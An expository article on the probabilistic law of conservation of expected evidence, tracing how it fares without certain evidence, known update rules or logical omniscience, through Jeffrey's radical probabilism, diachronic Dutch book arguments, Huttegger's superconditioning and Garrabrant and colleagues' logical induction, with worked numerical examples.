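# Conservation of expected evidence without logical omniscience: radical probabilism and logical induction

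## The law and what it assumes about logic

Conservation of expected evidence is a law of probability theory. Under this law, a reasoner's current credence in a hypothesis, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, equals its expected later credence. This expected value is the average of the credences it might come to hold, weighted by the probability it now assigns to each. Someone who expects, on balance, to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the law in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007).

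The usual proof of the law assumes a reasoner that knows every truth of logic and mathematics and changes its mind only when it observes something. People also change their minds by thinking, for example by finishing a calculation or following an argument, without observing anything new about the world. Whether the law holds for them too is a question for both epistemology and mathematical logic, and the answer depends on which of the proof's assumptions one drops.

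### One piece of evidence

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. P(H|E) stands for the conditional probability of H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). H can be true in only two ways, together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

Rewriting each term by means of the conditional probability gives the law:

P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not-E)P(H|not-E).

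Suppose a doctor thinks a test has a 0.2 chance of coming back positive. Her credence that the patient has an infection would be 0.9 after a positive result and 0.15 after a negative one. Her current credence must therefore be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. She has a 0.2 chance of going up by 0.60 and a 0.8 chance of going down by 0.15, so her expected change is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.

The doctor can predict the direction of her change of mind rather well, since she will end up less confident four times out of five, but she cannot expect a change on average. The direction is even more predictable for someone testing a favourite theory. Suppose their credence in the theory is 0.9, and the theory is certain to pass the test if true and would pass half the time if false. The chance of a pass is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a pass would raise their credence only to about 0.947. A failure,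 with a chance of 0.05, would reduce it to zero. Yudkowsky draws the general moral that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

It also follows that if E would raise the credence in H, the absence of E must lower it (so long as E is neither certain nor impossible). Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a 1631 book. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches were thought to pretend to be good. A judge who knew in advance that he would reason like this should have been convinced of the woman's guilt before he asked about her life.

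### From one moment to the next

The equation contains only credences that the doctor holds at a single moment. P(infection | positive) is a ratio of two of her present credences, and it is a further claim that she will adopt this number when the result arrives. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that Bayes' theorem relates credences a person holds at one time and does not by itself determine how those credences should change.

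The usual rule for revising credences is Bayesian updating, in which an agent who learns E replaces their credence in H with their old value of P(H|E). Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) calls this rule "rigid" because learning E sets the probability of E to 1 and leaves every probability conditional on E unchanged.

Changing the rule shows why it matters. Suppose a doctor has the same present credences but moves to 0.9 after a positive test and ignores a negative one, staying at 0.30. The equation still holds for her because it concerns only her present credences. But her later credence will average 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42. If she knows this, she expects her credence to rise by 0.12, although nothing in her present opinions justifies the increase.

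With Bayesian updating in place, the law extends to evidence that can take many forms. If exactly one of E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ will turn out true, the same argument gives

P(H) = P(E₁)P(H|E₁) + P(E₂)P(H|E₂) + … + P(Eₙ)P(H|Eₙ),

and each conditional probability on the right is a credence the reasoner may hold tomorrow. So, in general,

credence in H today = today's expectation of tomorrow's credence in H.

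The law also applies to estimates of quantities. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that a Bayesian reasoner who could predict the direction of an update would make the update beforehand. They call this the martingale property. "Direction" here has to mean direction on average, as the doctor's case shows.

In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity that changes over time and whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. De Econometrist (2026) gives the example of a gambler's wealth in a fair game. It may fluctuate widely, but the best prediction of tomorrow's wealth is today's wealth. According to *The Origins of the Word “Martingale”* (Mansuy, 2009), gamblers used the word for a betting system, typically doubling the stake after every loss so as to come out ahead with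 the first win. The mathematician Jean Ville met such gamblers and borrowed the word for his thesis. Joseph Doob, who was asked to review the thesis, then used it in the book that made it standard.

### Logical omniscience

The argument so far has assumed that the reasoner's credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. This assumption is stronger than it may seem, because a coherent reasoner must have credence 1 in every logical truth and, whenever A implies B, at least as much credence in B as in A.

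Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difficulty in *Logical Induction* with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it credence 0. Either way, a coherent reasoner cannot be unsure about the digit. It has to know every logical consequence of what it accepts, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

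A person can be unsure what a computer program will output for two reasons. They may know the program but not its input, which might depend on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know both but not have worked out the result. Thinking longer can resolve the second kind of uncertainty, but it can't reveal how the coin landed. Ordinary probability theory can represent only the first kind.

The law therefore holds trivially for a coherent reasoner's calculations, which never change its credences. For any theorem T and hypothesis H, P(T) = 1, so P(H and T) = P(H) and P(H|T) = P(H). But mathematicians do learn from proofs and calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues report that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The standard theory cannot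 represent one mathematical fact as evidence for another.

The classic defence of coherence also counts against anyone who has not finished calculating. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that an incoherent reasoner is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.1 that a certain digit of pi is a 7. They would consider ten cents a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can sell them the ticket and gain ten cents if it is a 4, or buy the ticket from them and gain ninety cents if it is a 7. Either loss is logically certain, since pi could not have had other digits. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with the complaint, made in 1990, that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact the reasoner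 lacks to run a Dutch book. It seems wrong to call the person irrational just because the bookmaker has done more arithmetic.

No computer, however powerful, can be coherent about all of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard system of axioms for the natural numbers that can express claims such as "this program prints 0". Coherence with all of PA requires credence 1 in each of its theorems and credence 0 in each sentence it refutes. Sentences it neither proves nor refutes may get values in between. A program that computed such credences would also let us sort sentences into two bins, with those above one half in the first and the rest in the second. Every theorem would be in the first bin and every refutable sentence in the second.

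No program can sort sentences in this way, as long as PA is consistent. Given any proposed sorter, one can write a program D that runs the sorter on the sentence "D prints 0", then prints 1 if the sorter classes the sentence as a theorem and 0 if it classes it as refutable. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) PA can prove what any finished computation printed, since checking this takes only arithmetic. So PA refutes "D prints 0" if the sorter classed it as a theorem and proves it if the sorter classed it as refutable, which makes the sorter wrong in either case.

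Any reasoner that is itself a program, however fast, must be incoherent about some sentence of arithmetic, and can at best approach coherence over time. One response, proposed in various forms by Hacking and others, is to require that B be at least as credible as A only once someone has proved that A implies B. But as Garrabrant and colleagues object, this does not specify what credences the reasoner should have before the proof, when it may suspect a connection it cannot yet establish.

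### Expecting the result of a calculation

A bounded reasoner has limited computation, so it can be uncertain about facts that logic already settles. Suppose it considers a digit of pi far beyond those it has computed and knows no shortcut for guessing such digits. Its credence that the digit is a 7 should be 0.1, since there are ten digits and it has no reason to favour any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues think a good reasoner should get this right. We would distrust the methods of a reasoner that, for no reason, was almost sure the digit was a 9.

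The reasoner plans to run a program that will print the digit. It assigns probability 0.1 to the program printing a 7, in which case its credence that the digit is 7 will rise to 1, and probability 0.9 to the program printing another digit, in which case that credence will fall to 0. Its expected later credence is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as its current credence. So the law can hold when a credence changes purely through calculation.

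The law holds here because the reasoner treats the printout as an observation and has noticed that "the digit is a 7" and "the program will print a 7" are either both true or both false. A less careful reasoner might give the first sentence credence 0.1 and the second 0.3, while intending to believe the printout. Its expected later credence in the first sentence would then be 0.3, even though its current credence is 0.1. Coherence rules out this mismatch, but a bounded reasoner is not fully coherent and may not have noticed the connection. The law is therefore not automatic for bounded reasoners, but a standard they may or may not meet.

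Someone with a faster computer may already know that the digit is a 4, and so can predict with certainty that the reasoner's credence will fall from 0.1 to 0. This prediction does not break the law, which concerns only the reasoner's own expectations. The same is true of ordinary evidence, where a laboratory technician who has read the test result knows which way the doctor's opinion will go. But the technician has seen something the doctor has not, while the owner of the faster computer may have no information about the world that the reasoner lacks.

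An example from Christiano and colleagues shows the same thing over many steps. Take the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120 and add up the sixth decimal digit of each. Before computing any of them, one would guess an average of 4.5 per digit, or 90 in total. The first digit turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty, the total is 78. At each step, the person doing the sum had no reason to expect the next digit to raise or lower the estimate on average. But someone who had already computed the digits would have known from the start that the estimate would fall by 12.

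### Three separate assumptions

The textbook version of the law, with its ideal Bayesian reasoner, therefore contains three assumptions which are easy to run together:

- The reasoner learns its evidence with certainty. After the test, the doctor's credence that it came back positive is exactly 1 or exactly 0.
- The reasoner knows its updating rule. It can say now what it would believe after each possible piece of evidence, and this is what lets it work out the expectation.
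- The reasoner is logically omniscient.

Certain evidence, a known rule for responding to it, and logical omniscience are separate assumptions, and any one can fail while the others hold. A doctor who knows all of mathematics, and exactly how she would respond to any test result, may have to read the strip in bad light and end up only 80 per cent sure of its colour. Another doctor, equally good at mathematics, may be sure to read the strip correctly but unable to say in advance how a positive result would change her beliefs. Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism, the view that rational changes of belief need not come from learning any proposition with certainty, assumes neither certain evidence nor a known rule. The reasoner waiting for a digit of pi will read the printout without error and knows exactly what it will then believe, but it doesn't yet know the digit, even though the digit follows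 from things it already accepts. Logical induction, a method for giving credences to mathematical sentences, is an attempt to describe what such a reasoner should expect of itself.

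## Radical probabilism: conservation without Bayes' rule

Richard Jeffrey developed radical probabilism in opposition to the philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis, whose dictum was "No probability without certainty". Lewis thought that people should revise their credences by conditioning on evidence, and that the evidence must be certain. According to Brian Skyrms's *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006), Jeffrey found this too restrictive and wanted a theory that allowed for every kind of learning.

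The researcher Abram Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, finds five assumptions in the view Jeffrey opposed:

- Dynamic belief: a reasoner has different beliefs at different times.
- Static rationality: at any one time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
- Empiricism: its only reasons for changing its beliefs are observations, meaning propositions that it learns.
- Dogmatism of perception: once it has observed something, it believes it with credence 1.
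- Rigidity: observing a proposition leaves every credence conditional on that proposition unchanged.

Dogmatism of perception and rigidity imply Bayesian updating. If learning E takes the credence in E to 1, then the new credence in H equals the new credence in H given E, which by rigidity equals the old P(H|E). Empiricism adds that no other change of belief is rational. Demski's radical probabilist keeps dynamic belief and static rationality but replaces the other assumptions with the single requirement that no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it. Static rationality means full coherence, including logical omniscience, so Jeffrey was not yet dealing with unfinished calculations.

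### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose someone sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80 per cent confident that it is red. A defender of Bayesian updating will look for an observation that the person is certain of and updated on. In Demski's invented dialogue, Jeffrey asks what that observation was. "I had an experience" may be certain, but it does not explain why the credence went to 0.8 and not 0.3. The exact pattern of light on the retina might explain it, but nobody knows that pattern.

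Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. Suppose experience moves the credence in B to q, and leaves every credence conditional on B or on not-B as it was. The new credence P′ in any other claim A must then be

P′(A) = qP(A|B) + (1 − q)P(A|not-B).

The doctor's credence in an infection would be 0.9 after a positive test and 0.15 after a negative one. If she reads the strip in bad light and ends up 80 per cent sure that it is positive, her new credence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. If she were certain that it was positive (q = 1), the rule would become ordinary Bayesian updating.

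Jeffrey's rule doesn't require evidence to be certain, but it still requires rigidity, which can be too strong an assumption. If the doctor learns afterwards that the lamp makes every strip look positive, she should take back most of what she concluded. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, objects that the rule does not account for later learning that undercuts an experience, or for how background beliefs affect what an experience supports. Jeffrey himself regarded the rule as one of many ways to update.

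Demski calls updates that change the conditional credences "fluid". People know in advance how they would respond to some surprises. If little green men landed in the garden, for example, they would conclude that they were hallucinating. But someone shown a convincing proof that P = NP might not know what to think until they had considered it carefully. A fluid update can change a credence to almost any value, but it can't raise a credence from zero. Demski wants such updates because people reach better conclusions when they think for longer, and he is surprised that Jeffrey arrived at the view without this motive.

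The rigid updates of Jeffrey's rule do not by themselves guarantee conservation of expected evidence, as Skyrms points out. The rule determines how a change in the reasoner's credence in B affects her other credences, but it does not limit how much her credence in B can change. The doctor's credence that the strip is positive is 0.2. If she expects that looking at it in bad light will, on average, raise that credence to 0.4, then her expected later credence in the infection is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45, compared with 0.30 now, even though she follows Jeffrey's rule exactly.

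### What the bookmaker has to know

A Dutch book argument can seem to show that the reasoner must update by Bayes' rule. The argument is due to David Lewis, and Briggs (2009) sets it out in *Distorted Reflection*. Suppose a doctor's credence that a patient is infected, conditional on a positive test, is 0.90, but she will move to 0.80 if the test is positive. Before the test, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 90 cents that pays a dollar if the patient is infected, and promises to refund the price if the test is negative. He also sells her, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the test is positive. Both prices are fair by her credences. If the test is negative, she gets her 90 cents back and loses the 2 cents. If it is positive, he buys back the first ticket for 80 cents, which she now considers fair. She loses 10 cents on that ticket and gains 8 on the other, so she again loses 2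 cents.

The bookmaker had to know in advance that she would move to 0.80. If she had moved to 0.95, the same trades would have cost him 13 cents. To be sure of a profit in that case, he would have had to buy the first ticket from her instead of selling it, and sell her the second at half the price and half the payout. Demski concludes that the argument applies only to reasoners who know how they will update. Even for them, it assumes that the evidence is certain, and without that assumption it supports only rigidity.

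Demski suggests that even if a reasoner cannot say how she will react to evidence E, her expected later credence in H, given that E turns up, should equal her present P(H|E). He warns that this may need extra conditions. The doctor's credence might end up at 0.80 or at 1 after a positive test, as long as the average she now expects in that case is 0.90.

Demski argues that a reasoner can know its own update rule fully and still be unable to anticipate the result of a computation before it finishes running it. This is a reply to the objection that every reasoner has some mechanism behind its updates, and that anyone who knew the mechanism could predict them.

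### Two tickets

The Dutch book for conservation requires much less of the bookmaker. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.60 in X today, and its expected credence tomorrow is 0.70. The bookmaker sells the reasoner a ticket for 70 cents that will pay tomorrow's credence in X, in dollars. He also buys a ticket from the reasoner for 60 cents that pays a dollar if X is true. The reasoner thinks both prices are fair, and the bookmaker has taken in a net 10 cents.

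If tomorrow's credence is 0.90, he owes 90 cents on the first ticket. The reasoner now values the ticket on X at 90 cents, so he sells it back at that price and uses the money to pay what he owes. If the credence is 0.20, he receives and pays 20 cents instead. He keeps the 10 cents in every case, and nobody needs to find out whether X is true. If the reasoner had expected its credence to fall, he would have reversed all the trades.

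A reader asked why this bookmaker is allowed to know how the reasoner will update. Demski replied that the bookmaker needs to know only the reasoner's present expectation, and that Dutch book arguments generally let the bookmaker see present beliefs.

The argument applies to calculation as well as observation. The careless reasoner's credence that a digit of pi is a 7 was 0.1, but its expected later credence was 0.3. The bookmaker can make 20 cents without knowing the digit by selling the reasoner the first ticket for 30 cents and buying the second from it for 10.

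The argument has premises one can question. The reasoner must be able to see that both tickets will be worth the same tomorrow, since otherwise it could not have foreseen the loss. Seeing this takes little logic, because it follows from the terms of the first ticket and the fact that the reasoner will trade at its own credence. Its credences about its later credence must also be coherent enough to give an expectation. Skyrms considers this less problematic than coherence about X, because tomorrow's credence will be settled tomorrow, whereas X may never be settled.

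The same reasoner must also be trading on both dates. If one stranger has credence 0.60 in X and another has 0.70, a bookmaker can buy from the first and sell to the second, and neither stranger has made a mistake. Briggs reports that David Christensen made a similar point about one person, whose beliefs at different times need not agree any more than those of two people. Briggs replies that nobody could plan or draw inferences unless their earlier and later selves fitted together better than two strangers do.

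A commenter pointed out that a much more powerful bookmaker might compute what the reasoner will believe tomorrow and bet accordingly. Demski answered with two standards for what counts as exploiting the reasoner. When logical uncertainty is not an issue, the bookmaker may know the reasoner's present beliefs but not its future beliefs or the outcome in the world, and he must be sure of a profit. Demski thinks this standard fails for bounded reasoners, because their future beliefs may be computable from their present ones. For them he adopts the standard of logical induction, which limits the bookmaker's computing power and counts the reasoner as exploited if the bookmaker can make unlimited profit, even if no single profit was guaranteed.

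In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) also want the bookmaker to have the same evidence and cognitive limits as the reasoner, so that a "sure loss" is one the reasoner could have known about. The two-ticket argument does well by this standard, since the bookmaker uses only prices that the reasoner has set.

### Today's prices and tomorrow's

Skyrms derives conservation from a more general fact about markets. Suppose an orange will cost one dollar tomorrow and an apple will cost either one dollar or two. Today an apple costs one dollar and an orange costs three. A trader can sell one orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with the proceeds and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow the two apples will be worth at least two dollars, and the trader will need only one dollar to buy the orange.

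Such a riskless profit is possible exactly when today's list of prices lies outside the convex cone of tomorrow's possible lists. The cone contains every list made by multiplying the possible lists by nonnegative numbers and adding the results. In the example, every list in the cone has oranges costing no more than apples. Skyrms then applies this result to probability by letting the goods be tickets that pay a dollar if some proposition is true, so that their prices are credences. If one of the tickets is certain to pay a dollar, it costs a dollar on both days, so the multipliers must add up to 1. To avoid a riskless profit, today's credences must then be a weighted average of tomorrow's possible credences.

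To show that the weights are the reasoner's own probabilities, Skyrms adds tickets on tomorrow's credences. One pays a dollar if tomorrow's credence in X is a. Another pays a dollar if tomorrow's credence in X is a and X is also true. If tomorrow's credence is something else, both tickets will be worthless. If it is a, the first will be worth one dollar and the second a dollars. In either case the second is worth a times as much as the first, so it must cost a times as much today. Writing P for today's credences and P′ for tomorrow's,

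P(X and P′(X) = a) = a × P(P′(X) = a).

Dividing both sides by P(P′(X) = a), provided this is above zero, gives

P(X | P′(X) = a) = a.

Under strong self-trust, today's credence in X, given that tomorrow's credence in X will be a, is a, or P(X | P′(X) = a) = a. Conservation follows by multiplying both sides by the probability that P′(X) = a and summing over all values of a. The left side becomes P(X) and the right side becomes the expected value of P′(X). For example, a reasoner who gives probability 0.4 to ending up at 0.9, and 0.6 to ending up at 0.4, must now have credence 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. Skyrms credits the expectation principle to Michael Goldstein (1983) and Bas van Fraassen (1984).

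Conservation does not in turn imply strong self-trust. A reasoner might think that its later credence in X is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and that X has a 0.3 chance of being true in the first case and a 0.9 chance in the second. Its present credence and its expected later credence are both 0.6, so conservation holds, yet it believes that its later credence will be high when X is probably false and low when X is probably true. Strong self-trust rules this out, but it is slightly too strong, because it fails for some sentences that refer to the reasoner's own credences.

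The derivation also assumes that the reasoner will know tomorrow what her credence is. Zollman and Dorst describe someone who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, and will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence is 0.75, but her present credence is 0.5. If she could observe her own uncertainty, she would infer that the coin had landed tails and lower her credence in heads to zero, and the law would hold. If she can't, she may remain at 0.5. A bookmaker who responds to her prices can exploit her, but stating a price would also tell her what her credence is. A bookmaker who must fix all his offers in advance can't be sure of a profit. Zollman and Dorst leave open which kind of bookmaker sets the right standard for her.

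Over infinitely many days, Skyrms's condition makes the reasoner's credences a martingale, so under standard assumptions the reasoner must be certain that its credences will eventually settle. This certainty doesn't guarantee that they will. In Demski's example, a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, both hypotheses return to probability one half, and the next toss raises one of them to two thirds. This happens infinitely often, so the credences never settle. The Bayesian didn't expect this because it had given a fair coin probability zero.

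Skyrms's derivation assumes that the credences on both days are probabilities. He justifies this by supposing that everyone eventually learns the truth about everything and settles all bets, "perhaps on Judgment Day". A ticket on a theorem would then be certain to pay, so it must already cost a dollar. The derivation therefore still assumes logical omniscience, although it doesn't require evidence to be certain. Skyrms notes that someone who doubts that every question will be settled, even in principle, need not obey the classical laws of probability. The requirement about convex cones still applies to such a person, because it concerns only tomorrow's possible prices.

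### Which future beliefs deserve trust

Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain to take it tomorrow expects to have credence 0.99 in being able to fly. By conservation, they should have that credence now, which is absurd. Yet a sensible person who doubts today that they can fly is open to a Dutch book. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from them today, for almost nothing, that pays a dollar if they can fly, then sell it back for 99 cents once they have taken the drug, so they lose nearly a dollar.

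Briggs responds by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Bets that reveal incoherence lose money in every possible world, including worlds where the person's beliefs are different. Bets against someone who distrusts their future self lose money only in worlds where that person has the beliefs that lead them to accept the bets. Briggs thinks self-doubt is often reasonable, and that strong self-trust is required only of people who are certain they will condition on true evidence. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, a reply to Briggs, rejects this test, arguing that its standard for coherence is too strict and that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

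For everyone else Briggs offers a corrected formula,

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the reasoner expects r to exceed the credence that true evidence would support. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and you know he can talk you into complete certainty either way. If he is going to convince you of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.90 plus half of the remaining 0.10, or 0.95, so D is 0.05. In the simplest version of the drug case, D cancels the whole effect of the drug, and learning that you will believe you can fly tells you nothing about flying.

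A radical probabilist can't adopt this solution unchanged, because Briggs measures D against Bayesian updating, which radical probabilism doesn't require. Demski instead says that the reasoner trusts a "virtuous epistemic process" and is willing to believe its next output. Suppose thinking would take the reasoner from its present beliefs to one new state, and a psychedelic pill would take it to another. The pill interrupts the process, so the reasoner has no reason to trust the resulting beliefs. Even when two processes are both rational, a reasoner following one may have no reason to trust the other, so switching between them midway may be irrational.

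When a commenter asked how this follows from the axioms, Demski conceded that it doesn't and called it the sensible interpretation of them. He also admits that people can't say exactly which changes continue their own thinking and which disrupt it. This matters because the law now applies only to changes the reasoner already regards as legitimate, and the Dutch book argument can't be used to tell which changes those are.

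### Hidden evidence

Given how freely a radical probabilist may change its mind, one might expect its updates to look nothing like Bayes. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that they can still be represented as Bayesian updates on hidden evidence, so long as they meet one condition. Let P be the present credences and P₁, …, Pₙ the possible later ones. Conditioning on exactly one of n propositions, perhaps in a richer language than the reasoner's own, can produce these shifts if and only if there are weights b₁, …, bₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

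P = b₁P₁ + … + bₙPₙ.

Huttegger calls this the general reflection principle. One direction is the familiar argument that a credence equals the average of its conditional credences. For the other, one attaches a label to each possibility. Suppose the credence in X is 0.60 and may move to 0.9 or 0.4. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 work, and give this table:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
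| X | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| not-X | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Conditioning on label 1 gives 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, and conditioning on label 2 gives 0.24/0.60 = 0.4. If both possible later credences had been above the initial credence of 0.60, no weights could have averaged them to 0.60, and no evidence could have accounted for the shifts.

The weights need not match the reasoner's credences. But if the reasoner has credences about which later state it will be in, and each later state is certain of itself, the weights must equal those credences, and strong self-trust follows. The condition applies to the whole range of possible updates. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell had already shown that, with finitely many possibilities, conditioning can represent any single change in credence that doesn't raise a probability from zero.

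Demski makes a related point with "virtual evidence", in which the reasoner multiplies its credences by a likelihood ratio without naming any proposition it has learned. This also fixes a defect in Jeffrey's rule, which can give different results depending on the order of updates. Suppose A and B each have credence 0.5 and are positively correlated, with probability 0.3 that both are true and 0.3 that both are false. Using Jeffrey's rule to move B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6 leaves B at about 0.615, while the opposite order leaves A at about 0.615. Two virtual updates, one for each proposition and each with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2, take both to about 0.62 in either order. Almost any change of belief can be described as a Bayesian update on suitable virtual evidence, but, as Demski told a commenter, one finds that evidence by working backwards from the change. The reasoner has therefore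 not used Bayes' rule to compute the change.

Huttegger takes the general reflection principle to be necessary but not sufficient for rational learning. He gives the case of two possible later states that each assign probability 0.9 to the other being the actual one. Each would be badly wrong about which state is actual, yet any weighted average of the two can serve as a prior from which conditioning leads to them. The labels exist mathematically even if they stand for nothing worth learning. The present and later credences in his theorem are also all coherent, so they assign the same probability to any theorem of arithmetic, and the hidden evidence cannot represent a calculation the reasoner hasn't finished.

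## Logical induction: expected future beliefs and self-trust

Jeffrey's reasoner can learn from evidence it is unsure of, but it has credence 1 in every theorem from the start. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, describes a reasoner that begins with almost no knowledge of logic and improves as it computes. Its credences obey a version of conservation of expected evidence, but only in the limit of a long sequence of sentences. The argument again uses betting, but the bettors have limited computing power.

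### A market in sentences

In a hypothetical market, every sentence φ of arithmetic has a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the share's price in dollars can serve as a reasoner's credence in φ. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at these prices on demand. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n.

A slow process supplies the reasoner with theorems. By day n it has produced a finite list Dₙ, and it never removes anything from it. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to assign good probabilities to sentences long before their proofs appear.

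Traders try to make money from bad prices. A trader's strategy for a day is a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into an order to buy some shares and sell others. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning the time it needs to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The order must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order.

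Without continuity, traders might be able to profit whatever prices the reasoner chose. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and it would always profit. But if a trader's trades must change continuously with the price, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must have some price in between at which it doesn't trade.

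The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and on any day most of them are still unproved. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's holdings in every world still possible on day n. A world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. It may still contradict PA in a way that no proof has yet revealed. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds possible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

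If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day. Until the theorem appears in the list, the trader might lose everything it has spent, but from then on it gains 50 cents a day without risk. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. Once "φ or ψ" is in the list, the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every remaining world.

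The definition also counts profits that a trader makes only in some worlds. Suppose PA neither proves nor refutes φ, and the price of φ falls towards 0. A trader with one dollar can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on. It can never lose more than its dollar, but in the worlds where φ is true, the value of its shares grows without limit. So a logical inductor's prices for undecidable sentences can't approach 0 or, by a similar argument, 1.

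Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market. Their algorithm lists all the efficiently computable traders, gives each a budget, and combines them, with ever smaller weights, into a single trader. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could the combined one. On day n, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world, which limits its total gain to less than one dollar. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, applied to a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, the rule must leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader can only buy at a dollar or sell at zero, so it cannot profit.

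A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges. If the price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. So a logical inductor can't behave like the Bayesian whose credences about a fair coin never settled. The limiting prices are also coherent, so the inductor approaches logical omniscience but never reaches it.

A logical inductor also learns patterns among theorems before it has proofs of them. If an efficient program writes down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n must tend to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction, and compare it to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

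### Expected values

Stating the conservation law requires expectations of logically uncertain variables as well as prices for sentences. A logically uncertain variable is a formula X with one free variable such that PA proves that exactly one number satisfies it. Examples are "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise" and the output of a program that always prints a number. The reasoner's later price for a sentence is also such a variable, because a program computes the prices.

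For a variable with values between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")].

If on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation is their average, 2.4/4 = 0.6. The estimate gets finer as n grows.

The more familiar method, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results, could give absurd answers here. A reasoner that hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value might price both "X is between 1/2 and 3/4" and "X is above 3/4" at 0.9. If we count each interval at its lower end, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.125, though X can't exceed 1. An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1.

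### Today's price and the expected later price

Two theorems carry the law over to this setting. In both, f is a "deferral function", which assigns to each day n a later day f(n), written m below. Theorem 4.12.1 concerns variables. If X₁, X₂, X₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables with values between 0 and 1, then

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)").

Theorem 4.12.2, "No Expected Net Update", concerns sentences. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, then

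Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)").

The sign ≈ₙ means that the difference between the two sides tends to 0 as n grows. The inner quotation marks show that on day n the reasoner can describe the later price only as the output of a program it hasn't yet run. A sequence is efficiently computable if some program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n. The program only has to write the sentence, and finding out whether it is true may take far longer.

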